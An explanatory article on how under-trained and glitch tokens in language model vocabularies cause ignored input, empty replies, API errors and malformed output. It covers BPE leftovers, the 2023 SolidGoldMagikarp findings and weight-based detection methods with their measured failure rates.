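# When Rare Tokens Break Language Models: Empty Replies, API Errors and Invalid Structured Output

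## How a prompt becomes tokens and a reply reaches the caller

A large language model processes text as tokens rather than as letters or words. A token is a chunk of text, or of the bytes that encode the text, that the model handles as one unit with its own number, the token ID. A program called the tokenizer converts text into token IDs and back, using a fixed vocabulary. The ten models that Tang, Qi and colleagues tested in *GlitchPatch* (2026) have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 entries. A model learns what an ID stands for only from where that ID appears in its training data.

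An under-trained token is one whose ID hardly appears in the training data. If a prompt contains one, the model may act as if it were absent, return nothing, repeat itself, answer about something else, or write output that other software cannot parse. Researchers call a token a glitch token when a model fails a simple task on it, such as repeating it. Because that label depends on the model and the test, a count of glitch tokens means little without a description of the test.

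Empty replies and error codes also have many causes unrelated to rare tokens, such as a length limit set too low, a safety filter or a server bug. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of the stages from the caller's text to the reply: tokenizer, chat template, embeddings, next-token probabilities, sampling, end token, decoding to text, parsing, safety filters and the final response.

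### From text to token IDs

The sample request in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, contains a single user message, "Say hello in one sentence." A program sends the request to OpenAI's API, the interface through which software calls the model, and the tokenizer splits the message into tokens.

Most current tokenizers split text by byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle any other word. BPE starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary.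 Many later tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters but otherwise follow the same procedure.

The 2015 paper includes a short program with a toy text of four words: *low* (5 times), *lower* (2), *newest* (6) and *widest* (3). Write · for the end of a word. The pair *e* + *s* occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*, and no pair occurs more often, so it goes first. (The program settles ties by taking the pair it met first.) Ten rounds give this:

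| Round | Pair joined | Count at that moment | New token | Occurrences left after round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 0 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 0 |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | 3 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 0 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 2 |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | 0 |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | 0 |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | 6 |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· | 5 |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi | 3 |

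Five of the ten new tokens no longer occur in the text that produced them. They were intermediate steps toward longer tokens, and plain BPE keeps them in its vocabulary. Suppose a model trains on these four words and a user then types *new* on its own. The tokenizer applies its merges in order, produces *new* plus the end-of-word mark, and passes on an ID that never occurred in the model's training.

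Sennrich and colleagues noted this in a footnote, giving the example *safeguar*, all of whose occurrences had merged into *safeguard*. They found no such token in their test data and thought the problem would be easy to solve by undoing the merges concerned. In any case, they left infrequent units out of their network's vocabulary. *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) gives another example, *Kentuc*, and *BPE Gets Picky* (2024), by Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, gives *entucky*.

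Deleting the fragments after training is awkward because a BPE tokenizer can form a token only if it can form both of the pieces that merge into it, as *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) explains, even when those pieces almost never remain as separate tokens. Without *entucky*, the tokenizer can't make the last merge that forms *Kentucky*. Chizhov and colleagues therefore delete fragments during training. After each merge, they compute the share of a token's occurrences that the merge used up, and they delete the token if that share reaches a threshold such as 0.9. In the toy text, *t* follows all nine occurrences of *es*, so the share is 1 and they delete *es* immediately. The tokenizer records merges and deletions in order and can replay both when it encodes new text.

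In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how common the leftovers are in widely used vocabularies by running six tokenizers over a large English web corpus. They flagged a token if it occurred much less often on its own than inside longer tokens, and if its neighbours were highly predictable, as *e* and *ing* are after *includ*. By that test, leftovers make up 5.07% of the plain-ASCII entries in the Qwen tokenizer and 8.02% of those in o200k_base, which OpenAI has used since GPT-4o. The cut-offs differ between types of tokenizer, so the percentages indicate an order of magnitude but can't be used to rank the tokenizers.

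A typing error can put a leftover fragment into a prompt. *assembly* is a single token, but *asssembly* can split into *ass* and *sembly*. When Sun and colleagues added errors of this kind to 10,000 quiz questions, Qwen-3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points and the larger Qwen-3-32B's by 0.98. On average, such a fragment lowers accuracy slightly, but it does not usually ruin the reply.

### Vocabularies built on other data

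Leftover fragments at least come from text similar to the model's training data. A worse mismatch arises because developers build the tokenizer before training the model, usually on a smaller collection of text. A string may be common in that collection but rare or absent in the model's training data, perhaps because someone filtered the data in between. The tokenizer then has a token for that string, but the model has had little or no training on it.

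*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) offers the best evidence that it matters whether a model and its tokenizer were trained on the same data. For each model, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of the vocabulary that looked most suspicious from the model's weights. They then counted the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 1% even in prompts designed to make it repeat them. GPT-2 XL failed on 67 of 999 candidates. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, failed on 200 of 999. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose developers built a new tokenizer on the model's own training data set, failed on 10 of 993. OLMo v1.7, which reuses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but trained on other data, failed on 178 of 993. The models differ in more than their data, so neither pair is a clean experiment, but in both pairs the model with the reused tokenizer failed on more tokens.

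BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so a single file can add odd tokens to the vocabulary. The makers of StarCoder2, a family of models for code, published the data behind their tokenizer, which let Land and Bartolo trace odd entries to their source. Several long tokens came from one document that demonstrated very long variable names in Java, using run-together filler Latin. *Ostschwizertütsch*, a name for a group of Swiss German dialects, came from a list of solutions for a word game.

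Other entries lack training by design. Developers reserve spare slots so they can add functions later without changing the vocabulary. Some tokenizers also include all 256 byte values, though 0xF5 to 0xFF never occur in UTF-8, the standard text encoding.

### The chat template and control tokens

A model's chat template is a fixed pattern that places markers around each message to show who wrote it. The markers show where the user's turn opens and closes, and where the reply should begin. They are control tokens, which are vocabulary entries that represent structure rather than ordinary text. Other control tokens end the reply or open a tool call, the model's request for an outside program to run a function. In many systems, the template first adds the markers as text, and the tokenizer then converts each one into its single reserved ID.

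Markers have a written form, so a tokenizer can mistake ordinary text for a marker. Land and Bartolo found signs that models had trained on tokens meant to stay unused. They suspect that code and tutorials about language models had quoted the markers, and that the tokenizers converted the quoted text into actual marker tokens. In a prompt, a pasted marker may end the user's turn early, and a server that strips markers to prevent this will delete part of what the user wrote. StarCoder2's tokenizer can produce a marker even when the text contains none, because it has no entry for the byte 0xF1 and substitutes an end-of-text token.

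### What training does to a token's two embeddings

The model uses each token ID to look up one row in a table of learned numbers. This row is the token's input embedding, and everything the model computes about that position starts from it. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, stress that a standard model looks up the ID once and then discards it, so no later layer can check which token it was. If the row carries little information, only the surrounding text can make up for it.

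The row learns only in training steps where its token occurs. Let $f_v$ be the frequency of token $v$, $BT$ the number of token positions in one training batch, and $\tau$ the number of steps. The expected number of updates is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_v] = \tau\left(1-(1-f_v)^{BT}\right) \approx \tau f_v BT \quad \text{for small } f_v.$$

Jaiswal and colleagues estimate how many updates a token's row receives in a training run of 200 billion tokens with 16,384 positions per batch. Tokens in their rarest tier, which occur once in a reference text of about 120 million tokens, can expect about 1,660 updates, while a token that never occurs gets none. Their figure for the most common tier, 1.66 billion, counts occurrences rather than updates. A row can change at most once per step, and the run has only about 12 million steps, so the most common tokens get about 7,000 times as many updates as the rarest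 tier.

The row may also be shrinking in the meantime, because many training programs use weight decay, which reduces the model's weights by a tiny factor at every step. Learning counteracts this only for tokens that occur in training. If each step removes 0.003% of an unseen token's row, about 5% of its original length is left after 100,000 steps. Land and Bartolo expect such rows to shrink toward zero if decay applies to them and otherwise to stay near their small starting values. GPT-NeoX's training code applies decay only to weights in use, so the rows of unseen tokens keep some length.

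Rare tokens can also affect other tokens. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tracked a language model's embeddings from the start of training and found that those of the rarest fifth of the vocabulary separated from the rest first, followed by those of the more common groups. The paper hypothesizes that the rare group causes the others to drift, but the order of events alone does not prove this.

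A token has a second set of numbers, the output embedding, and this one changes at every step whether the token occurs or not. To choose the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$ and compares it with the output embedding $u_w$ of every token $w$ in the vocabulary:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{u_v\cdot h}}{\sum_w e^{u_w\cdot h}}.$$

Training raises the probability of the token that really came next and lowers all others. For a token $v$ that was not the right answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to $u_v$ is $p_v h$, so the update moves $u_v$ a little way against $h$. A token that is never the right answer gets these pushes and no others. All such tokens drift in a similar direction, away from the model's average output vector, and Land and Bartolo interpret this direction as a means by which the model reliably gives them very low scores. (It also makes them detectable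 from the weights.)

Models therefore struggle to repeat an under-trained token because its input embedding contains little information about what to repeat and its output embedding makes the token nearly impossible to produce. One problem can occur without the other. In AI21's Jamba model, the control token that opens a text had clearly occurred in training, but only as input, so the model never learned to predict it and never gave it a probability above about one in a hundred million. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use a single table for input and output embeddings, so training updates on the output side also change the input embedding.

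### From probabilities to a reply

The model now has a probability for every token, and the server uses these to pick one token, a step called sampling. Callers can adjust how it picks. OpenAI's API accepts a temperature from 0 to 2, with higher values making the choice more random. Its top_p setting restricts the choice to the most likely tokens, so a value of 0.1 keeps only those that make up the top 10% of the probability. If the caller has asked for a fixed output format, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break it. The server appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities.

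The loop normally stops when the server samples the end token. If this is the first token it samples, the reply is complete and empty. The loop can also stop at a length limit. OpenAI counts a model's reasoning tokens, which do not appear in the reply, towards the same limit as the visible text, so a model can reach the limit before it starts its answer.

The tokenizer then turns the IDs back into text. Because one character may take several tokens, OpenAI's API lets callers see the bytes behind each token and combine them, according to its *Chat* reference page. If a reply stops between two of these tokens, its last bytes don't form a complete character.

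Software on the server then parses the model's output, separating visible text from reasoning and tool calls, often by using control tokens as boundaries. The caller's program may parse the result again, typically as JSON, a common text format for structured data. OpenAI warns that a model does not always write valid JSON when it calls a tool, and may add parameters that the caller never defined. A safety filter can also withhold the reply or end it early.

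### The stop reason and the token count

The caller receives the reply's text along with a stop reason and a usage record. In OpenAI's sample response, the text is "Hello! How can I assist you today?", the stop reason is "stop", and the usage record lists 19 prompt tokens and 10 completion tokens, none of them used for reasoning.

The stop reason records how generation ended. OpenAI's main values are "stop", "length" for a reply that hit the limit, "tool_calls" for a reply that calls a tool, and "content_filter" for one with content removed by a filter. "stop" covers both a natural end and a stop sequence, which is a string the caller has chosen to end generation. The server omits that string from the returned text, so a reply that begins with it looks empty but still has the value "stop". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate values for these two cases, "end_turn" and "stop_sequence",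 and others for refusals, paused work and a full context window (the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once).

A refusal from Anthropic's API arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, while failed requests return a code in the 400s or 500s. A program that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal. Anthropic still reports usage for a refused reply and bills for the output tokens up to the refusal.

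The token count is most useful when a reply has no text. Anthropic describes empty replies with "end_turn" and exactly two or three output tokens, and gives two common causes, neither of which involves a rare token. The caller has either added text straight after a tool result or sent the model's finished reply back with nothing new. An under-trained token that makes the model end its turn at once could produce the same record, so these fields can narrow down the possible causes but cannot confirm which one is responsible. An empty reply that used thousands of tokens and stopped at the length limit suggests that reasoning used up the allowance.

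### Five failures

With ignored input, the model replies as if all or part of a non-empty prompt were missing, for instance by asking the user for a word the prompt already contains. With empty output, the request succeeds but returns no visible text. With an API error, the request fails and the caller gets an error code instead of a reply. A schema violation is output that the caller's program cannot parse, or that lacks the fields and types the caller required. The fifth failure, the silent wrong answer, is a fluent, well-formed reply about the wrong thing.

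| Stage | Failures that can arise there |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer and chat template | Ignored input (text stripped or turned into a control token); API error (server rejects the request) |
| Input embedding | Ignored input; silent wrong answer |
| Next-token probabilities and sampling | Silent wrong answer; schema violation; empty output (end token comes first) |
| Length limit | Empty output (reasoning uses the allowance); schema violation (structure breaks off) |
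| Decoding to text | Schema violation (incomplete characters) |
| Parsing | API error; schema violation; empty output (text filed under the wrong heading) |
| Safety filter | Empty output |

The silent wrong answer is the hardest of the five to catch. Tang and colleagues give the example of *fortawesome*, a single token that differs from *fort awesome* by one space. The model described a library of website icons when given the version with the space, but a game about building forts when given the version without it. Neither the stop reason nor the token count distinguishes these replies, and a user who had never heard of the icon library would have no reason to doubt the reply about the game.

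## GPT-3 and ChatGPT in 2023: strings the models could not repeat or did not seem to see

Rumbelow and Watkins found the first widely discussed glitch tokens by accident in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research, and described the discovery in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were building a tool that searches for prompts to make a language model produce a chosen reply. This works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings, so they grouped the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters, and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster to see what its members had in common.

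The same few strings kept coming up, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they rarely belonged to the cluster they appeared in. (Many tokens in this vocabulary begin with a space, so a space inside the quotation marks is part of the token.) A web search turned up nothing useful, so Rumbelow and Watkins tried the strings on ChatGPT. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT returned "distribute".

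### What the models replied

ChatGPT had no temperature setting and changed from day to day. Rumbelow and Watkins ran most of their tests at temperature 0 on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 has the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-2, so they could try strings found by examining GPT-2's weights on a model whose own weights were not public. Their twelve prompts, listed in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), differ only in word order, politeness and the type of quotation mark.

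Many replies were evasions, such as "I can't hear you" or "I don't understand". Others claimed that the user lacked permission: "You are not authorized to access this information." The rest varied a good deal. The replies below answered prompts of the form "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?", with small changes of wording:

| String in the prompt | Reply from davinci-instruct-beta |
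|---|---|
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |
| " strutConnector" | C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L |
| " TheNitrome" | "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'." |

The second reply contains "SpaceEngineers", another string that the model could not repeat on request. The fragment " newcom", an ordinary token that the model had no trouble with, appeared in roughly 15% of the many thousands of completions, and nobody found out why.

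Some substitutions were consistent enough to tell models apart. In a Twitter thread from that February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a user noted that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", while text-davinci-002 gave "disperse". A commenter on the second post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with the string, and the answer began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide, Spread", all close in meaning to *distribute*. The model therefore treated the token as a particular wrong word in both tasks, rather than merely failing to spell it.

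To find more cases, Rumbelow and Watkins ran the whole vocabulary through davinci-instruct-beta, then sent the few thousand failures to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens, of which they judged 133 "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly word fragments of the kind byte-pair encoding leaves behind, and ChatGPT tended to complete them, returning "sovereignty" for "ignty", for example. Rumbelow and Watkins admit that they divided the two groups by judgement.

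The results of these tests could depend on punctuation. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is the single token 30905. After a space, it splits into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated it without difficulty. A user who left out the quotation marks could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Different replies at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the server should always pick the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but prompts with the odd tokens often got different replies. The prompt containing " guiActiveUn" produced "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often, and a second attempt with "StreamerBot" often produced an evasion instead of the insult.

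Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the cause was rounding error. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and a server that divides its work differently from one call to the next may change the order. Usually this has no visible effect because one token is much more probable than the others. But if two tokens have probabilities of 30.0% and 29.9%, a tiny error is enough to swap them, and the rest of the reply may then be completely different because every later token depends on the earlier ones. On this account, near-ties are common after an under-trained token because it leaves the model with several almost equally likely continuations.

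The guess is plausible, but neither author could inspect GPT-3's calculations. If it is right, unstable output is a poor test for a glitch token. In the comments under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, one user reported the same instability with ordinary prompts, where the probability of a likely token could shift by about 1% between calls.

### Strings missing from the prompt

The reply "I didn't hear you" would make sense if the prompt had a gap in it. One commenter tested this idea on ChatGPT with 龍喚士, a term from a Japanese mobile game. When asked "What is 龍喚士?", ChatGPT answered that it had not received enough information and asked for more context. The commenter then told it to repeat the original question, and it returned "What is?"

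ChatGPT's first answer fits the two-word question that it then gave as the original, though the answer looks like a refusal or a failure to understand a foreign word. The commenter concluded that at least some of the recorded evasions were replies to a prompt with the string missing.

Longer sentences gave similar results. A user asked ChatGPT to repeat exactly a story in which Unicorn Princess "went on 龍契士 with her friend Beelzebub" and learned "the true meaning of 龍喚士". ChatGPT left out both strings without marking the gaps, so in its reply she "went on with her friend Beelzebub" and the sentence stopped at "the true meaning of".

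Other tokens took on a meaning from the words around them instead of disappearing. "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans" came back with "person" in place of "Mechdragon", and in a Chinese sentence the same string became 金, the character for gold. Told to repeat "2+5=ertodd" without changing anything, ChatGPT wrote "2+5=7". This test proves little, as its author noted, because ChatGPT also answered 7 when "[blank]" replaced "ertodd" in the prompt.

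When ChatGPT repeated a sentence with "ertodd" between two commas, it dropped both the token and one of the commas. 龍契士 could have the same effect. The user who found this compared it to the way the brain fills in the eye's blind spot. A simpler explanation is that a model repeating a sentence is still predicting likely text one token at a time, and two commas in a row are very unlikely in English. If the token contributes nothing, that low probability is enough to remove the extra comma.

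The most careful of these informal tests varied the letters in front of "ertodd", which is part of the larger token " petertodd":

| String in the prompt | How the tokenizer split it | What ChatGPT returned |
|---|---|---|
| " ertodd" | space, ertodd | nothing |
| " aertodd" | a, ertodd | a |
| " qwertyertodd" | q, wer, ty, ertodd | qwerty |
| " etertodd" | e, ter, t, odd | etertodd |
| " four-seatertodd" | four, -, se, ater, t, odd | four-seatertodd |

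All five strings contain the letters *ertodd*. ChatGPT dropped those letters only when the tokenizer had made them a single token, and otherwise repeated the whole string. The user published the splits for nine strings in all, and the pattern holds for every one. A filter that searched the text for a banned name, or a difficulty with the spelling, would have affected all nine, so this is strong evidence that the problem was the token itself.

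Failure to repeat a string is much weaker evidence that the model never "saw" the token. A repetition test requires the model to both read the string and write it. Since training also makes an under-trained token very hard to produce, a model might read it correctly and still be unable to write it. The repeated story and the *ertodd* series would look the same either way. ChatGPT's request for more context about 龍喚士 is better evidence, because it could have answered that question usefully without writing the string.

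Other tokens clearly did affect the output. Before mid-February, a request for a poem about " petertodd" often produced a poem about ChatGPT itself. Prompts with a real gap in that position instead produced requests for clarification or literal-minded verse about emptiness, so the model was evidently not treating the token as a blank, as it had first seemed to. It still missed what the user meant. text-davinci-003 came closer with " gmaxwell", the user name of a Bitcoin developer, which it associated with cryptocurrency, blockchain and mining.

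"Ignored input" is therefore a fair description of what users observed, and for 龍喚士 it may also describe what happened inside the model, but it does not fit every string on the list. The tests are also limited. A handful of people ran them in a chat window whose model changed without notice, most lack a count of how many attempts gave the reported result, and nobody can rerun them on the same version of ChatGPT.

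In a related failure, ChatGPT responded to most of the odd tokens by writing an opening quotation mark and then stopping. A commenter on the second post pointed out that the model producing its end-of-text token in place of the string would explain this. Nobody could check this from the chat window, which showed neither token IDs nor a stop reason.

### Where the strings came from

Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where the posts appeared, identified many of the sources within days. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" are names of Reddit users who were regulars on r/counting, where people count upwards together, one number per comment. Some members had posted there tens or hundreds of thousands of times. One commenter found the names in a GitHub repository for a program that updates the community's leaderboard.

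This suggests that the names were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary, so byte-pair encoding merged each into one token. Before the model was trained, someone presumably filtered out comments that contained only a number, which removed most occurrences of the names. The filtering is an inference, since OpenAI did not publish the data. ChatGPT at one point returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "406" for " Smartstocks", which would make sense if the remaining occurrences of those names in its training data were mainly next to numbers.

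Another large group of strings came from games. 龍喚士, "Mechdragon" and " Leilan" come from Puzzle & Dragons. サーティワン, Japanese for "thirty-one", seems to come from the same game, since the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, once sponsored a dungeon in it. " attRot" is a variable in Kerbal Space Program, a space-flight simulator, and "ForgeModLoader" belongs to software for modifying Minecraft. The creator of TPPStreamerBot explained in the comments that it had copied a streamer's chat messages to Reddit during Twitch Plays Pokémon, an event in which thousands of viewers controlled one game.

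Strings such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" come from online shops. The vocabulary also has "InstoreAndOnline", "oreAndOnline" and "oreAnd", which look like intermediate steps in the merges that built the longer string. Like *entucky*, they are leftovers, but they are even less likely to occur alone.

Two later investigations used OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a September 2024 LessWrong post, claims to have found the source of almost every string on the 2023 list by searching this text and prompting GPT-2 for the surrounding context. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counted how many of 20,610 OpenWebText files contained each token. Most of the known glitch tokens were rare there, and most tokens with very low or zero counts also failed when tested. A reconstruction can't give exact counts for the original data, but finding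 the link between rarity and failure in both directions is better evidence than a list of odd names with plausible origins.

### Closeness to the centre, or too little training

Rumbelow and Watkins had first noticed the tokens because of where their embeddings lay. They first guessed, wrongly, that these were the shortest embeddings in the table. They then guessed that they were the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which was right for GPT2-small and GPT-J. This also explains why the strings kept appearing in the cluster search, since in a space with hundreds of dimensions a point near the average tends to be close to almost every other point.

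To see whether that position could also explain the failures, Rumbelow and Watkins gave three models a prompt with three examples of a string being copied, followed by a new string to copy. They used 85 odd tokens, 100 English words and 100 random strings of letters and digits.

| | GPT2-small | GPT2-xl | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output embeddings | shared | shared | separate |
| Average distance from the centre | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
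| Distance of one odd token | 1.53 (" externalToEVA") | 3.34 ("rawdownload") | 0.06 (" attRot") |
| Odd tokens copied | 18 of 85 | 43 of 85 | 17 of 85 |
| English words copied | 82 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Random strings copied | 89 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every random string, though most of them had surely never appeared in its training data, because such strings split into short, familiar tokens. The difficulty arises when an unfamiliar string has a token of its own.

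In GPT2-xl, the odd tokens were about as far from the centre as any token could be, and it repeated more of them than the other two models did. The researchers took this as a hint that closeness to the centre makes a token harder to repeat. But GPT2-xl still failed to repeat half of the odd tokens, compared with 2 of 100 ordinary words, so a token can fail without being near the centre. Even in GPT2-small, four strings from the 2023 list, including "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", are among the twenty tokens farthest from the centre.

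A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* raised a more basic objection. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so the training steps that lower an unseen token's output score also move its input embedding. The embedding's position therefore mostly reflects how the model learned not to output the token, and reveals little about how the model processes it as input. The commenter said that someone who worked on GPT-3 had told them it has separate tables. If so, it was luck that GPT-2's embeddings led to strings that fail in GPT-3, and the embeddings do not explain why those strings fail.

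GPT-J complicates the objection a little, because it has separate tables and its odd tokens sit even more tightly around the centre. Sharing therefore can't be the only cause of that pattern. The second explanation, a mismatch between the data used to build the vocabulary and the data used to train the model, covers both cases. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the embeddings of such rarely seen tokens may have stayed close to their starting values, which could differ from model to model. Their position would then be a side effect of too little training, near the centre in one model and far from it in another, while the failure to copy occurs in all three. The later frequency counts also favour this explanation. It doesn't predict which wrong reply a token will produce, and no one has explained why " SolidGoldMagikarp" in particular came out as "distribute".

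### The change of February 2023 and " davidjl"

ChatGPT's behaviour had changed while the two researchers were testing it. Asked to repeat " Smartstocks", it first answered "Followers", then "406" a couple of weeks later, and by the time of the first post it stopped after the opening quotation mark. On 14 February 2023, nine days after that post, the failures they had been studying disappeared from ChatGPT. Watkins wrote that OpenAI seemed to have patched it overnight. He was inferring this from outside the company, and a filter, further training or a new vocabulary could all have looked the same to a user. The GPT-3 models in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models, kept failing.

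Rumbelow and Watkins had expected GPT-4 to keep the 50,257 tokens of its predecessors. A commenter suspected that it would have more, and pointed to cl100k_base, a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in a tokenizer library that OpenAI had recently published. GPT-4 came out in March with that vocabulary. By April, LessWrong users were collecting strings that GPT-4 could not repeat. One of them, " davidjl", was already on the GPT-3 list. It is the first part of davidjl123, the username of another prolific member of Reddit's r/counting. Before OpenAI's changes in February, ChatGPT had responded to a question about davidjl123 by either cutting its reply short or answering about something else.

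## Two counts of failing tokens, from model weights and from behaviour

The 2023 lists of failing tokens depended on personal judgement about which replies were strange. From 2024, researchers tested vocabularies more systematically. Some searched a model's weights for tokens that showed signs of missing training, then used prompts to confirm that they failed. This method typically puts the share of failing tokens between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Others gave the model a short quiz about every token, and an October 2026 preprint that did this for ten models reported failure rates of 11.86% to 19.50%. Both ranges can be right because the tests count different things as failures.

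### Tokens that typed text cannot produce

Before looking for under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo set some vocabulary entries aside. They decode each token to text and encode that text again. If a different ID comes back, the token is unreachable, meaning that no text a user types will produce it. They also exclude tokens that hold only some of the bytes of a character, because nobody can write such a token into a prompt on its own, and they list control tokens separately.

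Most unreachable tokens result from a configuration mistake and do little harm by themselves. For example, Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces. The weights for these tokens look completely untrained, but when a user types one of the emoji, the tokenizer encodes it as other tokens.

Problems arise when a tokenizer behaves differently in use than it did in training. Land and Bartolo found that Stability AI's StableLM2 had untrained but reachable multi-digit tokens, inherited from an older vocabulary. The tokenizer was supposed to split numbers into single digits, which would have made these tokens unreachable, but one version had a configuration error. With that version, an ordinary number in a prompt could become a token that had never occurred in the model's training. OLMo had the opposite mismatch, partly because of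 a change in a software library. More than 200 of its tokens for runs of spaces and line breaks were unreachable, although many of them had occurred in training.

### Two measurements on the weights

Land and Bartolo look for either input embeddings that have shrunk or output embeddings that have moved in the direction typical of unused tokens, depending on how the model stores its embeddings.

If the model has separate tables for input and output, they use the length (norm) of the input embedding $e_i$ of token $i$:

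$$\|e_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_k e_{i,k}^2}.$$

The shorter the embedding, the more suspicious the token. This measurement needs nothing except the table itself.

It doesn't work for models with a single shared table, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, whose rows move at every training step. For these models, Land and Bartolo start from a set $R$ of tokens that are known to be unused, such as reserved slots or byte values that never occur in UTF-8. They average the output embeddings $u_i$ of that set,

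$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i,$$

and then compute the cosine distance between this average and the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

A distance of 0 means a token's embedding points in the same direction as the average unused token's embedding, and a distance of 1 means the two are at right angles. Here too, a low value is suspicious.

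Cosine distance requires someone to supply a good reference set, and the norm depends on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so its unused rows never shrank and Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. The norm also misses control tokens that occur only in inputs, such as the one that opens a text in Jamba.

### The check with prompts

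Both measurements rank the vocabulary from most to least suspicious, but neither provides a cutoff. Land and Bartolo therefore take the top 2% and test whether the model can be made to output each token.

They use three very repetitive prompts. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, shows 19 completed repetitions of the token, and leaves the next one for the model to finish. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which the assistant begins its answer by quoting the string. The third is just the token over and over again. The model generates three tokens for each prompt, and the test records the probability of the target token $t$ at each position. With $j$ for the prompt and $k$ for the position, Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if

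$$\max_{j,k}\; p_{j,k}(t) < 0.01.$$

A token passes if its probability reaches 1% even once in nine chances. The prompts also vary the quotation marks and spaces around the token. A token that begins with punctuation can merge with a neighbouring quotation mark, and the test then measures the wrong token.

This test is lenient, so the counts are conservative. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens for GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not for GPT-2. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass the test but still cause wrong replies in normal use.

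### How well the method works on OLMo

The best evidence that the measurements detect rarity comes from OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. Land and Bartolo compared the model's weights with how often each token occurred in the first pass through that data. The measurements tracked the counts across ten orders of magnitude, so they distinguish fairly rare tokens from common ones as well as identify untrained tokens.

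They then used the same model to see what they lose by testing only 2% of the vocabulary. Ranked by the norm of the input embedding, the top 2% contained 993 candidates, and the check confirmed 175 of them. When they ran the check on all 49,575 eligible tokens, it confirmed 191. The ranking had therefore put about 92% of the failures into the first 2% of the list, and only 16 were left among the other 48,582 tokens. (Other versions of the measurement confirm between 177 and 179 candidates, which would explain the 178 in their main results.)

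The ranking alone would have overcounted failing tokens, because more than 800 of the 993 candidates passed the check. A short embedding doesn't prove that a token fails, though it is a reason to test it.

Land and Bartolo give 0.1–1% of the vocabulary as the typical range across models. Individual models fall well outside it on both sides:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed of tested | Share of vocabulary |
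|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 of 1,280 | 0.01% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 255,029 | 75 of 5,012 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 of 639 | 0.06% |
| Command R (35B) | 255,029 | 306 of 5,012 | 0.12% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.23% |
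| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.62% |

The largest figures are probably too low, because the method tests only 2% of the vocabulary and so cannot find more failing tokens than that. For Qwen1.5 32B, more than four in five of the candidates failed, and there is no reason to think the failures stop at the cut-off.

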